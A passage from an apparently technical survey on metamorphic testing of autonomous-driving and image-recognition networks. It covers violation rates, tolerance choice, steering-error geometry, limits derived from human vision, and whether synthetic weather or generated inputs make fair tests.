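| Speed-limit sign appears: slow down | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian appears: slow down at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian appears, then gets closer: slow down, then slow down more | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines disappear: same steering angle | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Trees replace buildings: same steering angle | 1% | 42% | 0% |
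| Day becomes night: slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |

The three networks had nearly the same average error on the original images, but the rules revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores did not show. For example, VGG16's steering depends on the buildings beside the road.

The two rules about a single pedestrian use the same 532 pairs. VGG16 violated the plain version 46 times and the 30% version 509 times. The New South Wales handbook tells drivers to slow down for pedestrians close to the road, but the researchers chose the 30% figure themselves. The 30% rule accounts for more than half of ResNet101's violations in the study.

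The plain version has the opposite weakness, because the slightest drop in speed satisfies it. A network that ignored the pedestrian, but whose output varied at random whenever the image changed, would fail about half the time. Epoch's failure rates of 55% and 57% are close to that, so it may not have been responding to pedestrians or signs at all. Deng and colleagues note that a pass doesn't show that a network slowed down because of the pedestrian.

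Deng and colleagues also asked people whether the verdicts made sense. They recruited 64 online workers, excluded three with less than a year's driving experience, and showed the rest a sample of 345 pairs with VGG16's predictions. The workers rated how reasonable each prediction was from 1 to 7. The ratings are mixed, although Deng and colleagues conclude that drivers generally agreed with RMT. For most rules, the predictions that RMT had flagged as violations got a median of 6, so drivers found them reasonable. Only the rules about trees and night-time had lower ratings. The sample also contained few violations for several rules, only about 5% for pedestrians, so it is weak evidence either way.

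### Sequences of relations

The rule about the approaching pedestrian links three pictures, since the speed has to fall when the pedestrian appears and again when the pedestrian comes closer. Deng and colleagues also linked three pictures in a rule about speed-limit signs, and ResNet101's violations rose from 15% to 59%. A network that has to meet two conditions instead of one will inevitably fail more often. If the three speeds were in random order, they would meet both conditions only one time in six.

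Liu, Luu and colleagues, in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, developed this idea into 75 relations in 18 patterns. Most compare one altered picture with another, such as light rain with heavy rain, or a red car in front with a blue one. Comparing sunshine with rain shows whether a network works in rain at all, while comparing different amounts of rain can show how much rain makes it fail.

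Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo were tested on the 5,615 images of the Udacity test set. Changing light rain to medium rain produced violations in 35.3% of cases for Rambo and 10.3% for Autumn. Changing light rain to heavy rain raised these figures to 51.5% and 15.1%. In DeepTest, Rambo had the fewest rain violations of the three networks tested there, so a network's ranking can depend on how the rain is drawn and which images the tester compares. For Chauffeur, changing the colour of the car in front from red to white produced violations in 21.6% of cases, and changing it from red to blue did so in 36.0%.

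These rates call for some caution because the paper is inconsistent about colour and rain. Its formulas for measuring violations include one for outputs that should stay the same and another for outputs that should change, and it lists the second for both colour and rain. But its discussion treats a steady angle as correct and calls networks with low rates robust. The results make sense only if the discussion is right and the paper lists the wrong formula.

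### Traffic codes read by language models

With RMT, a person still has to read the handbook and write the rules. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models for this, starting from 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three models each turned every rule into a relation of the form "given a type of road, when the software makes a certain change, then the car should respond in a certain way." Another check selected the best candidate based on whether it matched the rule and was consistent with itself.

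Another model described the time of day, weather, road and nearby objects in each source clip, so that the system could pick a relation that suited the scene. Image-editing software then made the change, and a video generator turned the edited picture into a short clip.

Three experts in metamorphic testing judged the relations, and over 93% of their ratings for each region agreed that a relation matched its traffic rule. One exception came from a German rule that drivers must not exceed the limit on a speed sign. The model turned this into a relation in which the car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, but a car already doing 40 km/h has no reason to slow down. Another came from a Californian rule that green means go. The relation required the car to keep its current speed, which is wrong for a car that is standing still. In both cases, the correct response depends on the car's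 current speed. Liang and colleagues therefore select only source clips in which the car is moving, or is above the limit.

Making the follow-up clips was harder than finding the relations. Only 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks, mainly because the editing software had failed to make the intended change. For nine relations written by people, the pass rate was higher in Germany (50%) and lower in California (39%).

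Liang and colleagues ran the tests on six driving networks. AutoMT had the highest violation rate for every network in both regions, from 9% to 28%, against 5% to 16% for the nine human relations. Its valid tests included 46 kinds of change, such as dust storms and collisions ahead, compared with nine. A higher rate is better only if the violations are real, so the researchers showed 118 pairs to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers' judgements matched the relations in 66.2% of cases. Given how often each side reported a problem, they would have agreed in about half by chance. About a third of the violations looked acceptable to the drivers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

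A network kept the same speed when snow appeared. This broke the relation, which required it to slow down, but drivers thought the conditions safe enough. Liang and colleagues reply that, in principle, drivers are expected to go slower in snow. People can therefore disagree even about the direction of an ordered change, and a requirement that speed not rise is easier to defend than a requirement that it fall.

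### Relations from symmetry

Handbooks and experts supply relations one at a time, and nobody can tell when the list is complete. In *NOETHER*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to derive them from mathematical structure instead. The name refers to Emmy Noether, who showed in 1918 that conservation laws in physics follow from symmetries.

The method starts from eight kinds of structure that a program's task may have. Two of them, symmetry and order, match forms in the table at the start of this section. A symmetry is a set of transformations that all obey the equivariance equation, such as all rotations of an object. An order means that when one input is at least as large as another in some respect, its output is always at least as large too, or always at most as large. The other six, such as reversal of time and the equivalence of database queries, have less to do with perception.

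Once somebody has listed the structures, an algorithm turns them into relations. For a network that classifies objects from a cloud of points, turning the object should not change its class, so the algorithm produces

‖f(Rx) − f(x)‖ ≤ 0.0001

for every rotation R. Here f(x) lists a probability for each class, the bars stand for the largest difference in any of them, and the tolerance allows for rounding. Li and colleagues give a short program that tries 100 random rotations. Their example is a network whose design guarantees this symmetry, so a violation would point to a programming mistake. For an ordinary network, the same relation would test what the network had learned.

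They prove that every relation the algorithm can derive from a single structure falls into exactly one of its patterns, though they concede that this follows largely from their definitions. They also found counterexamples, in nuclear reactor physics, to the stronger claim that the patterns cover every property expressible with the same mathematical operations. People still have to supply the initial list of structures, and for a road they would have to decide whether left and right are symmetrical, which is the same difficulty as with the mirrored picture.

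Li and colleagues had three language models sort 18 relations from reactor software into the patterns, and 17 fitted. The other required that a small change in the input cause only a small change in the output. The framework does not yet include relations of this kind, which matter for perception because they include requirements that a network tolerate any slight disturbance to an image.

### Requirements with no relational form

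Some requirements are about one output and become weaker when a tester turns them into a comparison. AutoMT's relation for a red light requires the car to slow down. In one test the car slowed down and satisfied the relation, but the drivers said it should have stopped. "Stop at a red light" fixes the speed at zero, and "do not exceed 50" sets an upper limit. A tester can check both on the new picture without a source input.

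Other requirements need ground truth. To check that a detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, somebody has to know how many pedestrians there were. Checking that a detector gives an unfamiliar object its right name also requires ground truth. A detector that labels an overturned trailer as a bridge may do so in sun and rain, in the original picture and in its mirror image, and satisfy every relation in the table. More generally, if a set of relations only compares labels with one another, a detector that satisfies them will still do so after the words "bridge" and "trailer" are swapped throughout its outputs. Testing those relations therefore cannot show which version of the detector uses the words correctly.

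Li and colleagues list agreement with correct labels among the things their framework leaves out. They give this as one reason their relations caught none of the wrong-sign faults they planted in a test.

A tester can include an object's label in a relation by adding a known object to the image. For example, if RMT pastes in a pedestrian, the tester can require the new list of detections to contain one more pedestrian. The label comes from the person who chose the cut-out and covers only that object, so testers cannot write such a relation for an object they have not thought of.

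## How much change to allow in the input and in the output

Two thresholds determine how demanding a relation is. One limits the change to the input, such as the thickest fog the system must handle. The other, the tolerance, limits how much the output may change. The requirement "With visibility of at least 100 metres, fog may change the steering angle by at most 1 degree" sets both.

A developer whose network fails this requirement could raise the visibility limit to 200 metres, but then the car must not drive itself in thicker fog. The developer could instead raise the tolerance to 5 degrees, which would let the car's steering change by up to that much in any fog. Testers therefore need to report both numbers. Zhang and colleagues counted the violations DeepRoad found at four bounds on the output, but the learned model that added the snow had no scale for its heaviness, so the counts don't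 show how much snow the networks could withstand.

### Tight and loose tolerances

As Tian and colleagues point out in *DeepTest* (2017), a tight tolerance raises false alarms, while a loose one lets faults through.

Suppose that 1,000 pairs of clear and foggy frames include 50 in which the fog has really upset the network. In the 950 harmless pairs, the difference between the two angles scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree. In the 50 faulty pairs, it scatters just as widely around 4 degrees. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected results are:

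| Tolerance | False alarms (of 950) | Missed faults (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 301 | 0 |
| 2° | 43 | 1 |
| 3° | 3 | 8 |
| 5° | 0 | 42 |

A tolerance of 3 degrees gives the fewest total mistakes but misses eight faults. If a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, 2 degrees is the better choice.

Testers rarely know these distributions, so somebody has to judge a sample of pairs, as drivers did for Liang and colleagues. A violation that drivers find reasonable may be a false alarm, and a pass that they find unreasonable may be a missed fault.

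Another approach is to take the threshold from the system's normal behaviour. *MarMot* set its alarm threshold from seven recordings of ordinary driving on one circuit. This shows what is unusual for a particular network, but a network whose output always fluctuates gets a loose threshold. "Normal" also covers a wide range. Ul Haq and colleagues found that removing the colour from the Udacity pictures changed their networks' steering by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, whereas the human driver's angle fluctuated by up to about 3 degrees on straight road.

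A tolerance can also have several levels. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) classifies changes in a detector's confidence and box positions as minor, small, moderate or large. Only moderate and large changes count as violations, and the paper leaves the boundaries to experts in each application.

Other thresholds also need to be fixed in advance. *AegisBench* (2026) tests software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures. For each model and dataset, it uses undamaged pictures to set the confidence a detector needs to report a person, then keeps that threshold for all 28 test conditions. A rescue team can't retune its detector when fog arrives, so retuning it for each condition would make the results look too good.

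### What one degree of steering does

The best justification for a tolerance is the harm that a larger error would cause. For steering, simple geometry gives an estimate. A car whose front wheels are turned by an angle δ drives in a circle of radius R = L / tan δ, where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. If the car should have gone straight, then after t seconds at speed v it is off course by about

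y = (vt)² / 2R = (vt)² · tan δ / 2L

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a steering error of 1 degree gives a turning radius of 160 metres and moves the car 0.3 metres sideways in one second. An error of 10 degrees, DeepRoad's smallest bound, gives a radius of 16 metres and moves the car about 3 metres sideways in the same time.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At 10 metres per second, the steering error must be below 2.7 degrees for the car to stay in its lane for one second. At 20 metres per second the limit falls to 0.7 degrees, because the sideways offset grows with the square of the speed. A single tolerance for all speeds is therefore too strict in town or too lax on a motorway.

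The duration of an error matters as much as its size. At 20 frames per second, a 10-degree steering error on one frame moves the car sideways by less than a centimetre before the next frame arrives, although it leaves the car pointing almost 2 degrees off course. A requirement based on harm should therefore specify how long an error may last.

The requirement should also say which angle it means. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so 10 degrees at the steering wheel is only 0.7 degrees at the front wheels, which moves the car about 0.2 metres in the example. The Udacity angles have no documented unit, so it is unclear which angle the 2.5-degree limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used refers to. Their estimate of one metre off course after 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h fits a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off its heading. A 2.5-degree error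 at the front wheels would keep the car turning and put it nearly 4 metres off course, while the same error at the steering wheel would put it about 0.3 metres off.

A limit on the average error can miss a short but serious error. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two networks with similar average errors on recorded driving. One drove successfully, while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The failing network's predictions on the recorded driving included one large error in a bend.

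### Small tolerances add up

Suppose a tester makes six versions of a clear frame, each foggier than the last, and requires the steering angle to change by no more than 1 degree at each step. A network whose angle shifts by 1 degree in the same direction every time would satisfy all six relations, yet its angle in the thickest fog would differ from its angle in clear weather by 6 degrees. At 10 metres per second, a 1-degree error would put the car 0.3 metres off course after one second, while a 6-degree error would put it 1.9 metres off.

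Adding more steps increases the total drift that a per-step tolerance allows. With 60 fog levels instead of six, the same tolerance allows a total drift of 60 degrees, so the test is weaker even though it looks more thorough. Requiring exact equality avoids this problem because it allows no change at any step, so no drift can accumulate.

One remedy is to compare every foggy version directly with the clear frame. Each can then differ from it by at most 1 degree, and any two foggy versions can differ by at most 2. Another is to divide a total allowance among the steps, so that if the total is 1 degree and there are six steps, each step is allowed a sixth of a degree.

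Tolerances also add up across different transformations. If fog and dusk may each change the angle by up to 1 degree, fog at dusk may change it by up to 2. This holds only if the dusk relation covers pictures that are already foggy. If it covers only clear ones, the two relations don't limit the combined change.

### Measuring the change to a picture

Limiting how much an input may change requires a way to measure the change. The settings of image-editing software are a poor measure because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture.

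Some researchers instead measure how much the picture changes. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for software that estimates motion and depth, uses SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. It sets weather, blur and colour changes to a score of about 0.7, but noise to 0.2, so that all would look about equally severe. People then viewed three versions of each picture and chose which looked reasonably corrupted. Their choices matched the benchmark's settings 87% of the time on average.

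Such scores describe what people see. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that image quality research studies human perception rather than performance on a machine's task. The machine's own performance also gives no obvious point at which the system should no longer have to cope. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the accuracy of all the detectors tested fell steadily as the damage to the pictures increased.

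### A limit taken from human sight

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human decisions to set the limit on how much a picture may change. It argues that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's.

One measure of visual change runs from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the change is invisible according to one standard image-quality measure, or if it improved the picture according to another, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). Otherwise the score is 1 − VIF, so a value near 1 means the change has destroyed almost all the visual information. One brightened picture of a car scores 0.507, and a heavily blurred one scores 0.985. VIF works for noise, blur, brightness and similar effects, but not for rotating or shifting a picture.

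To choose transformations, Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that a change to a single image could represent. They began with 50 transformations from two software packages and ended up with eight that represent different hazards and vary continuously in strength. For each one they define two requirements:

- **Correctness preservation:** accuracy on pictures changed by up to a limit t_c must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals. Checking this requires labels.
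- **Prediction preservation:** among pictures changed by up to a limit t_p, the share that keep their original label must be at least as high as among pictures that have hardly changed at all. Checking this requires no labels.

Requiring a classifier to preserve its predictions is a metamorphic relation applied to a whole set of pictures. Requiring it to preserve correctness is different, and a very poor classifier can meet that requirement. In one example, the image classifier ResNet50 is right about one of three original pictures and two of six brightened ones. It preserves correctness because both shares are a third, but it doesn't preserve its predictions because it changes its answer for one of the six.

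To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant decided whether it had contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. For photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the researchers gathered 40,000 answers on changed pictures and 40,000 on originals. They sorted the pictures by the amount of visual change and set each limit where human performance fell by a statistically significant amount. They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures with much lower resolution.

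| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

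(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's running text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.) People coped with severe blur and noise but much less well with altered colours. The contrast figures are strange because on ImageNet people began to change their answers at 0.28 but stayed as accurate as before up to 0.77, while on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell first. New mistakes may have cancelled out corrected ones, or the estimates may be imprecise.

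### ResNet50 with added noise

The check is statistical. Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 ImageNet pictures and added Gaussian noise, which is random speckle over the whole picture, up to the human limit of 0.91. ResNet50 classified 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions correctly, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

To pass, a model must show with 95% confidence that there is no drop at all. The upper end of the confidence range therefore has to be zero or less, but here it is

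0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45

so ResNet50 does not satisfy the requirement. It also fails on prediction preservation, where the drop is 0.11 points, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the upper end is 0.85.

"Not satisfied" here means that the test failed to show that the requirement was met, not that noise harms ResNet50. Subtracting 1.645 × 0.61 instead of adding it gives −0.55, so the results are also compatible with a slight improvement under noise.

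With that much spread, ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would be an impossible accuracy of 100.5%. Larger batches would reduce the spread, but a model whose accuracy really dropped, even slightly, would still fail. The requirement sets a carefully measured limit on the change in the input but allows no drop in accuracy. If it had allowed a drop of two percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed.

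None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues checked satisfied either requirement with 95% confidence, but some failed by much more than others. The ImageNet models lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less, while one CIFAR-10 model lost eight points when the contrast changed. A few ImageNet models kept their labels slightly more often than required, but the margin was too small for 95% confidence.

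Checking both requirements revealed differences that accuracy alone would not have shown. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model came second of seven on a standard benchmark and on correctness preservation, but last on prediction preservation, with a gap of six percentage points. The rankings of the ImageNet models are much less informative, because many of the gaps between them are smaller than the spread measured for ResNet50.

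### Whether people set the right limit

The human limits depend on how Hu and colleagues measured them. A driver can look at an obstacle for longer than the fifth of a second that participants had, and would probably recognise it through heavier frost. The limits also depend on the number of participants, because with more of them the significance test can detect a smaller drop in performance, which would set a lower limit.

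The limits also depend on the set of pictures. For frost, t_c is 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures look blurry even before any changes. Hu and colleagues found that random samples of 60% of their ImageNet pictures gave similar curves, so the limits can apply to new pictures of the same kind. A carmaker could reuse its limits for new road scenes from the same area taken with similar cameras, but it would need a new experiment if the camera resolution changed.

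Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found a way to reduce this work. They had 7,718 people sort images with 14 kinds of damage into 16 categories. People performed similarly under four kinds of noise, and also under five kinds of blur, so human results for one kind of noise can stand in for the others. Models still need a separate test for each kind, because at high strengths they performed better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, while people did about equally well under both.

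Shen and colleagues also replaced the single limit with a curve showing performance from no visual change to complete destruction, and compared the areas under the human and machine curves. None of their 21 models matched the average person's accuracy over the whole range, and blur caused the largest gap. But under Gaussian noise, three models were more accurate than people once visual change exceeded 0.85, where people's accuracy fell quickly but the models could still pick out some objects.

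Models compared even better with people a year later in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which distorted pictures in six artificial ways that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as covering them with stickers or geometric shapes. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions and did far better on three, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that redrew the picture as bent vertical lines. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures.

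Human sight is therefore better as a minimum than as the upper limit. It is reasonable to require a system to recognise what a person recognises at a glance. But a car will sometimes meet fog in which people see nothing, and a requirement that stops at the limit of human sight doesn't cover what the car should do there. The upper limit has to come from the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive.

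### From one label to boxes and labels

The 2022 experiments only covered classification. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to object detectors by splitting detection into finding an object and naming it. They use precision, the share of reported objects that are right, and show that

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located

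If a change to the picture lowers neither factor, it can't lower their product. A detector that satisfies separate requirements for locating and naming therefore satisfies the requirement for detection as a whole. But a detector can satisfy the overall requirement without satisfying both separate ones, because a gain in one factor can offset a loss in the other.

Separate requirements for locating and naming can reveal differences between detectors that average precision misses. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 at finding people in a standard set of photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the two requirements, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for naming. A developer who mainly needs to know that something is in the road might prefer the second.

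The paper's abstract in the programme of ESEC/FSE (2023), a software engineering conference, reports that checks on 13 widely used detectors revealed new weaknesses. The human evidence is narrower than for classification, because participants saw only two transformations, frost and changed brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, a page of supplementary material. The method also requires choosing a threshold for how much two boxes must overlap before a detector counts as having located an object.

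### Allowing a stated share of violations

A requirement that covers every input fails at the first violation, and few networks would pass it. An alternative is to state how often violations may occur:

P( distance between f(T(x)) and S(f(x)) > ε ) ≤ ρ

Here ε is the tolerance, as before, and ρ is the largest acceptable share of violations, such as 1%. The probability depends on how the tester draws the inputs and the transformations. Prediction preservation is a requirement of this type, with ρ set to the share of violations the system already shows on pictures that have hardly changed.

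Research on deliberate attacks has also moved toward measuring how often models fail, though most of it looks for the worst possible disturbance within a given size. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to methods that estimate the proportion of disturbances that make a model fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer them. Protecting a model against every disturbance can lower its ordinary accuracy and require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. For some classes of problem, tolerating even a tiny share of failures avoids nearly all of the lost accuracy and extra data.

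Testers can estimate how often a relation fails by dividing the number of violations by the number of tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports an average violation rate of 18% from about 550,000 tests of 36 relations on text.

Showing that a violation rate is low takes many tests. If n independent tests produce no violation, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below ρ once (1 − ρ)ⁿ is at most 0.05, or n is roughly 3/ρ. A limit of 1% requires 299 tests without a violation, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. Frames from the same video aren't independent. At 20 frames per second, 30,000 consecutive frames cover only 25 minutes of driving, perhaps all on one road.

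The violation rate also depends on the mix of tests. Hu and colleagues sampled transformation strengths uniformly, but acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. A detector that violates a relation on 1% of pictures overall may violate it on every picture of a pedestrian in dark clothes, so a safety requirement needs separate limits for the groups and conditions that matter.

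For steering, the spacing of the violations matters too. In 100 seconds of video at 20 frames per second, a limit of 1% allows 20 violations. The car may have time to correct each one if they are spread out, but 20 in a row last a full second, and in that time a 10-degree error at the front wheels moves the car 3 metres sideways. A requirement could rule this out by also limiting the number of consecutive violations.

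## Whether the transformed input is a fair test

The violation counts so far are reliable only if each follow-up input was a fair test. Suppose software meant only to add rain to a picture of a straight road also makes the road bend left. A network that correctly steers left then violates the relation, while one that keeps going straight satisfies it even though it would leave the road.

Fairness involves three easily confused properties. An input is realistic if it looks like something the sensor could have recorded. It is valid if a competent person can still interpret it as belonging to the task. A transformation preserves the label if the correct answer stays the same. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a classifier's input as valid if a person can confidently assign it one of the classifier's labels. They point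 out that a digitally altered dog may look very unreal and still be recognisable as an animal.

Each property can hold without the other two, or be the only one missing, as these changes to a picture of a straight road show:

| Change | Realistic? | Valid? | Same steering angle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lines drawn across the picture as rain | no | yes | yes |
| Convincing rain, but the road now bends left | yes | yes | no |
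| Convincing fog that hides the road completely | yes | no | yes |
| A cartoon left bend painted over the road | no | yes | no |
| A grey rectangle over the whole picture | no | no | yes |
| A photograph of dense fog on a different, winding road | yes | no | no |

If nobody can interpret the picture, or if the right steering angle has changed, a violation is not evidence against the system. A person would drive on without trouble despite the white lines, so a network that swerves has a real weakness, though perhaps one that no weather on the road would ever trigger. Validity and label preservation therefore determine whether a test is fair, and realism determines how much the result matters.

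### Drawn weather and learned weather

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog and rain are unrealistic. Its foggy pictures look like a dimmed original mixed with smoke, whereas the effect of real fog varies with distance. Its rain is just lines drawn over the picture, but real rain also wets the lens or windscreen and blurs the view. They conclude that it is hard to tell whether a wrong steering angle comes from a flaw in the network or from a poor test picture. This doubt applies to most of DeepTest's violations, which came from fog and rain. Even if the pictures are unrealistic, the violations show that the network copes less well than a person with a strange-looking picture, as long as a person can still make out the road.

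The snow and rain scenes that DeepRoad produces with a learned generator look better but are harder to control. If the generator removes a tree, the correct steering angle stays the same, but removing a car might change it. Zhang and colleagues had no good measure of image quality, so they included example images in the paper for readers to judge.

The published version of DeepRoad also checks whether a picture resembles the training data of the network being tested. It uses VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects, to extract features that describe the picture's content and texture, then compresses those features to three numbers. It averages the picture's distances to the 100 nearest of 600 training pictures and rejects the picture if the average is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100% of real rainy frames, 85% of real snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones.

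Zhang and colleagues want the check to warn drivers when a car meets conditions its network was not trained for. Rejecting rain makes sense for that purpose if the network was trained only on sunny pictures. But the check would be useless as a filter for test pictures, because it measures how unfamiliar a picture is and would discard nearly all pictures of real bad weather.

### Fog from a formula

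Fog has a simple optical model. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add fog to clear street photographs:

observed = scene · t + airlight · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here "scene" is a pixel's colour in clear air, "airlight" is the colour of the fog, and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. The distance to the object in that pixel is d, and β is the thickness of the fog. Two objects at the same distance have the same airlight term, so subtracting one pixel's colour from the other's cancels it. This leaves their difference in clear air multiplied by t, so t is also the share of the contrast that survives.

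With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 50 metres away has t = exp(−1.5) = 0.22, so 22% of its contrast survives. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands close to a wall and is 60 levels darker than it on a camera's scale of 0 to 255. In this fog, the difference shrinks with distance as follows:

| Distance | Contrast that survives | Levels between pedestrian and wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 86% | 52 |
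| 25 m | 47% | 28 |
| 50 m | 22% | 13 |
| 100 m | 5% | 3 |
| 200 m | 0.2% | 0.1 |

At 100 metres, the camera's own noise could easily cover the remaining difference between the pedestrian and the wall. At 200 metres, that difference is so small that rounding will nearly always give both the same pixel value. Even a perfect detector would fail a relation that requires unchanged detection in this fog, because it would have to report a pedestrian without any sign of one in the picture.

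A fairer relation covers only objects that are still visible. Visibility is officially defined as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β, or 100 metres in this example. A tester who knows each object's distance could require detection to stay the same wherever at least 20% of the contrast remains, which here means up to 54 metres. Experiments on human sight could help set that percentage.

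A uniform overlay doesn't match the formula because it ignores distance. If software blends the same amount of grey into every pixel, leaving 22% of the contrast, a car 5 metres ahead fades as much as one 50 metres ahead. In real fog with β = 0.03, the nearer car would keep 86% of its contrast.

To use the formula, the software needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues worked with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded with a pair of cameras. Comparing the left and right pictures gives distances, but with many errors and large gaps. Their software divides each picture into about 2,000 patches and fits a flat surface to each patch that has enough reliable distances. It gives each remaining patch the surface of a reliable patch close to it in colour and position. *SynFog* (2024) notes that the resulting fog still has holes and abrupt jumps.

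The model also assumes the fog is equally thick everywhere and the airlight is constant, which is generally true only by day. Other methods try to apply physical knowledge to more kinds of weather. For example, *AutoWeather4D* (2026) changes the weather in driving videos by editing G-buffers, which store information such as the geometry behind each pixel.

### When a 5 turns into a 1

Researchers have studied label preservation most closely for simple classifiers. Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that alter images until a classifier changes its answer. From each program, they took 100 altered images of handwritten digits and 100 of photographed house numbers, all of which started as a 5. For ImageNet, they took 20 altered pictures of pizza from each of four programs. They asked 220 people what the images showed, and two people judged each image.

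People found most of the house-number images valid, but on average only 38% of the valid ones still showed a 5. For one program, Sinvad, 90% were valid and only 9% still showed a 5. One of its images looked like a 1, so a classifier that answered "1" would have been right, but the program would have recorded a failure. This happens because a program that searches for a changed answer can succeed either by finding a weakness in the classifier or by changing the digit.

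Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and rejects an image if the rebuilt version is too poor. The network is trained on the classifier's training data, so it rebuilds similar images best. The validators agreed with people on 78% of images, but differed widely from them in some cases. One program redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines. People accepted 61% of these, while one validator accepted 1% and the other none. Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture, including Sinvad's, of which people accepted only 60%. Like DeepRoad's check, the validators measure how similar an image is to the training data, not whether its label has changed.

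Newer image generators haven't solved this problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three types. Two of them were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network that detects fakes, and diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. A search program adjusted each generator's inputs until a classifier changed its answer, and 364 people judged the results. With the larger of two search steps, the numbers were:

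| Pictures | Generator | Apparent failures | Valid to both judges | Valid with label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
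| Pizzas | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 162 of the diffusion model's 429 apparent failures came from fair tests. The share ranged from 4 of 95 for house numbers to 63 of 73 for pizzas, so a high share for one kind of picture doesn't imply a high share for another.

Software that adds weather doesn't search for a way to turn one object into another, so it should produce a smaller share of unfair pictures. But testers look mainly at the pictures that produce violations, and unfair pictures are much more common among those than among all the pictures.

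### Keeping the road in place

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) changes the weather, season or scenery around a simulated car. The driving network receives the edited picture, and the simulator carries out its commands. The study compares three ways of editing:

- Instruction editing gives the model the whole picture and a command such as "change season to autumn".
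- Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road and redraws everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then redraws the whole picture lightly, following the outlines of the original, so that the road and its new surroundings fit together.

Afterwards, a validator marks the road in the original and edited pictures and discards the edit if the similarity score is below 0.9 out of 1. It discarded about 48% of the instruction-edited pictures, 12% of the refined ones and less than 1% of the inpainted ones.

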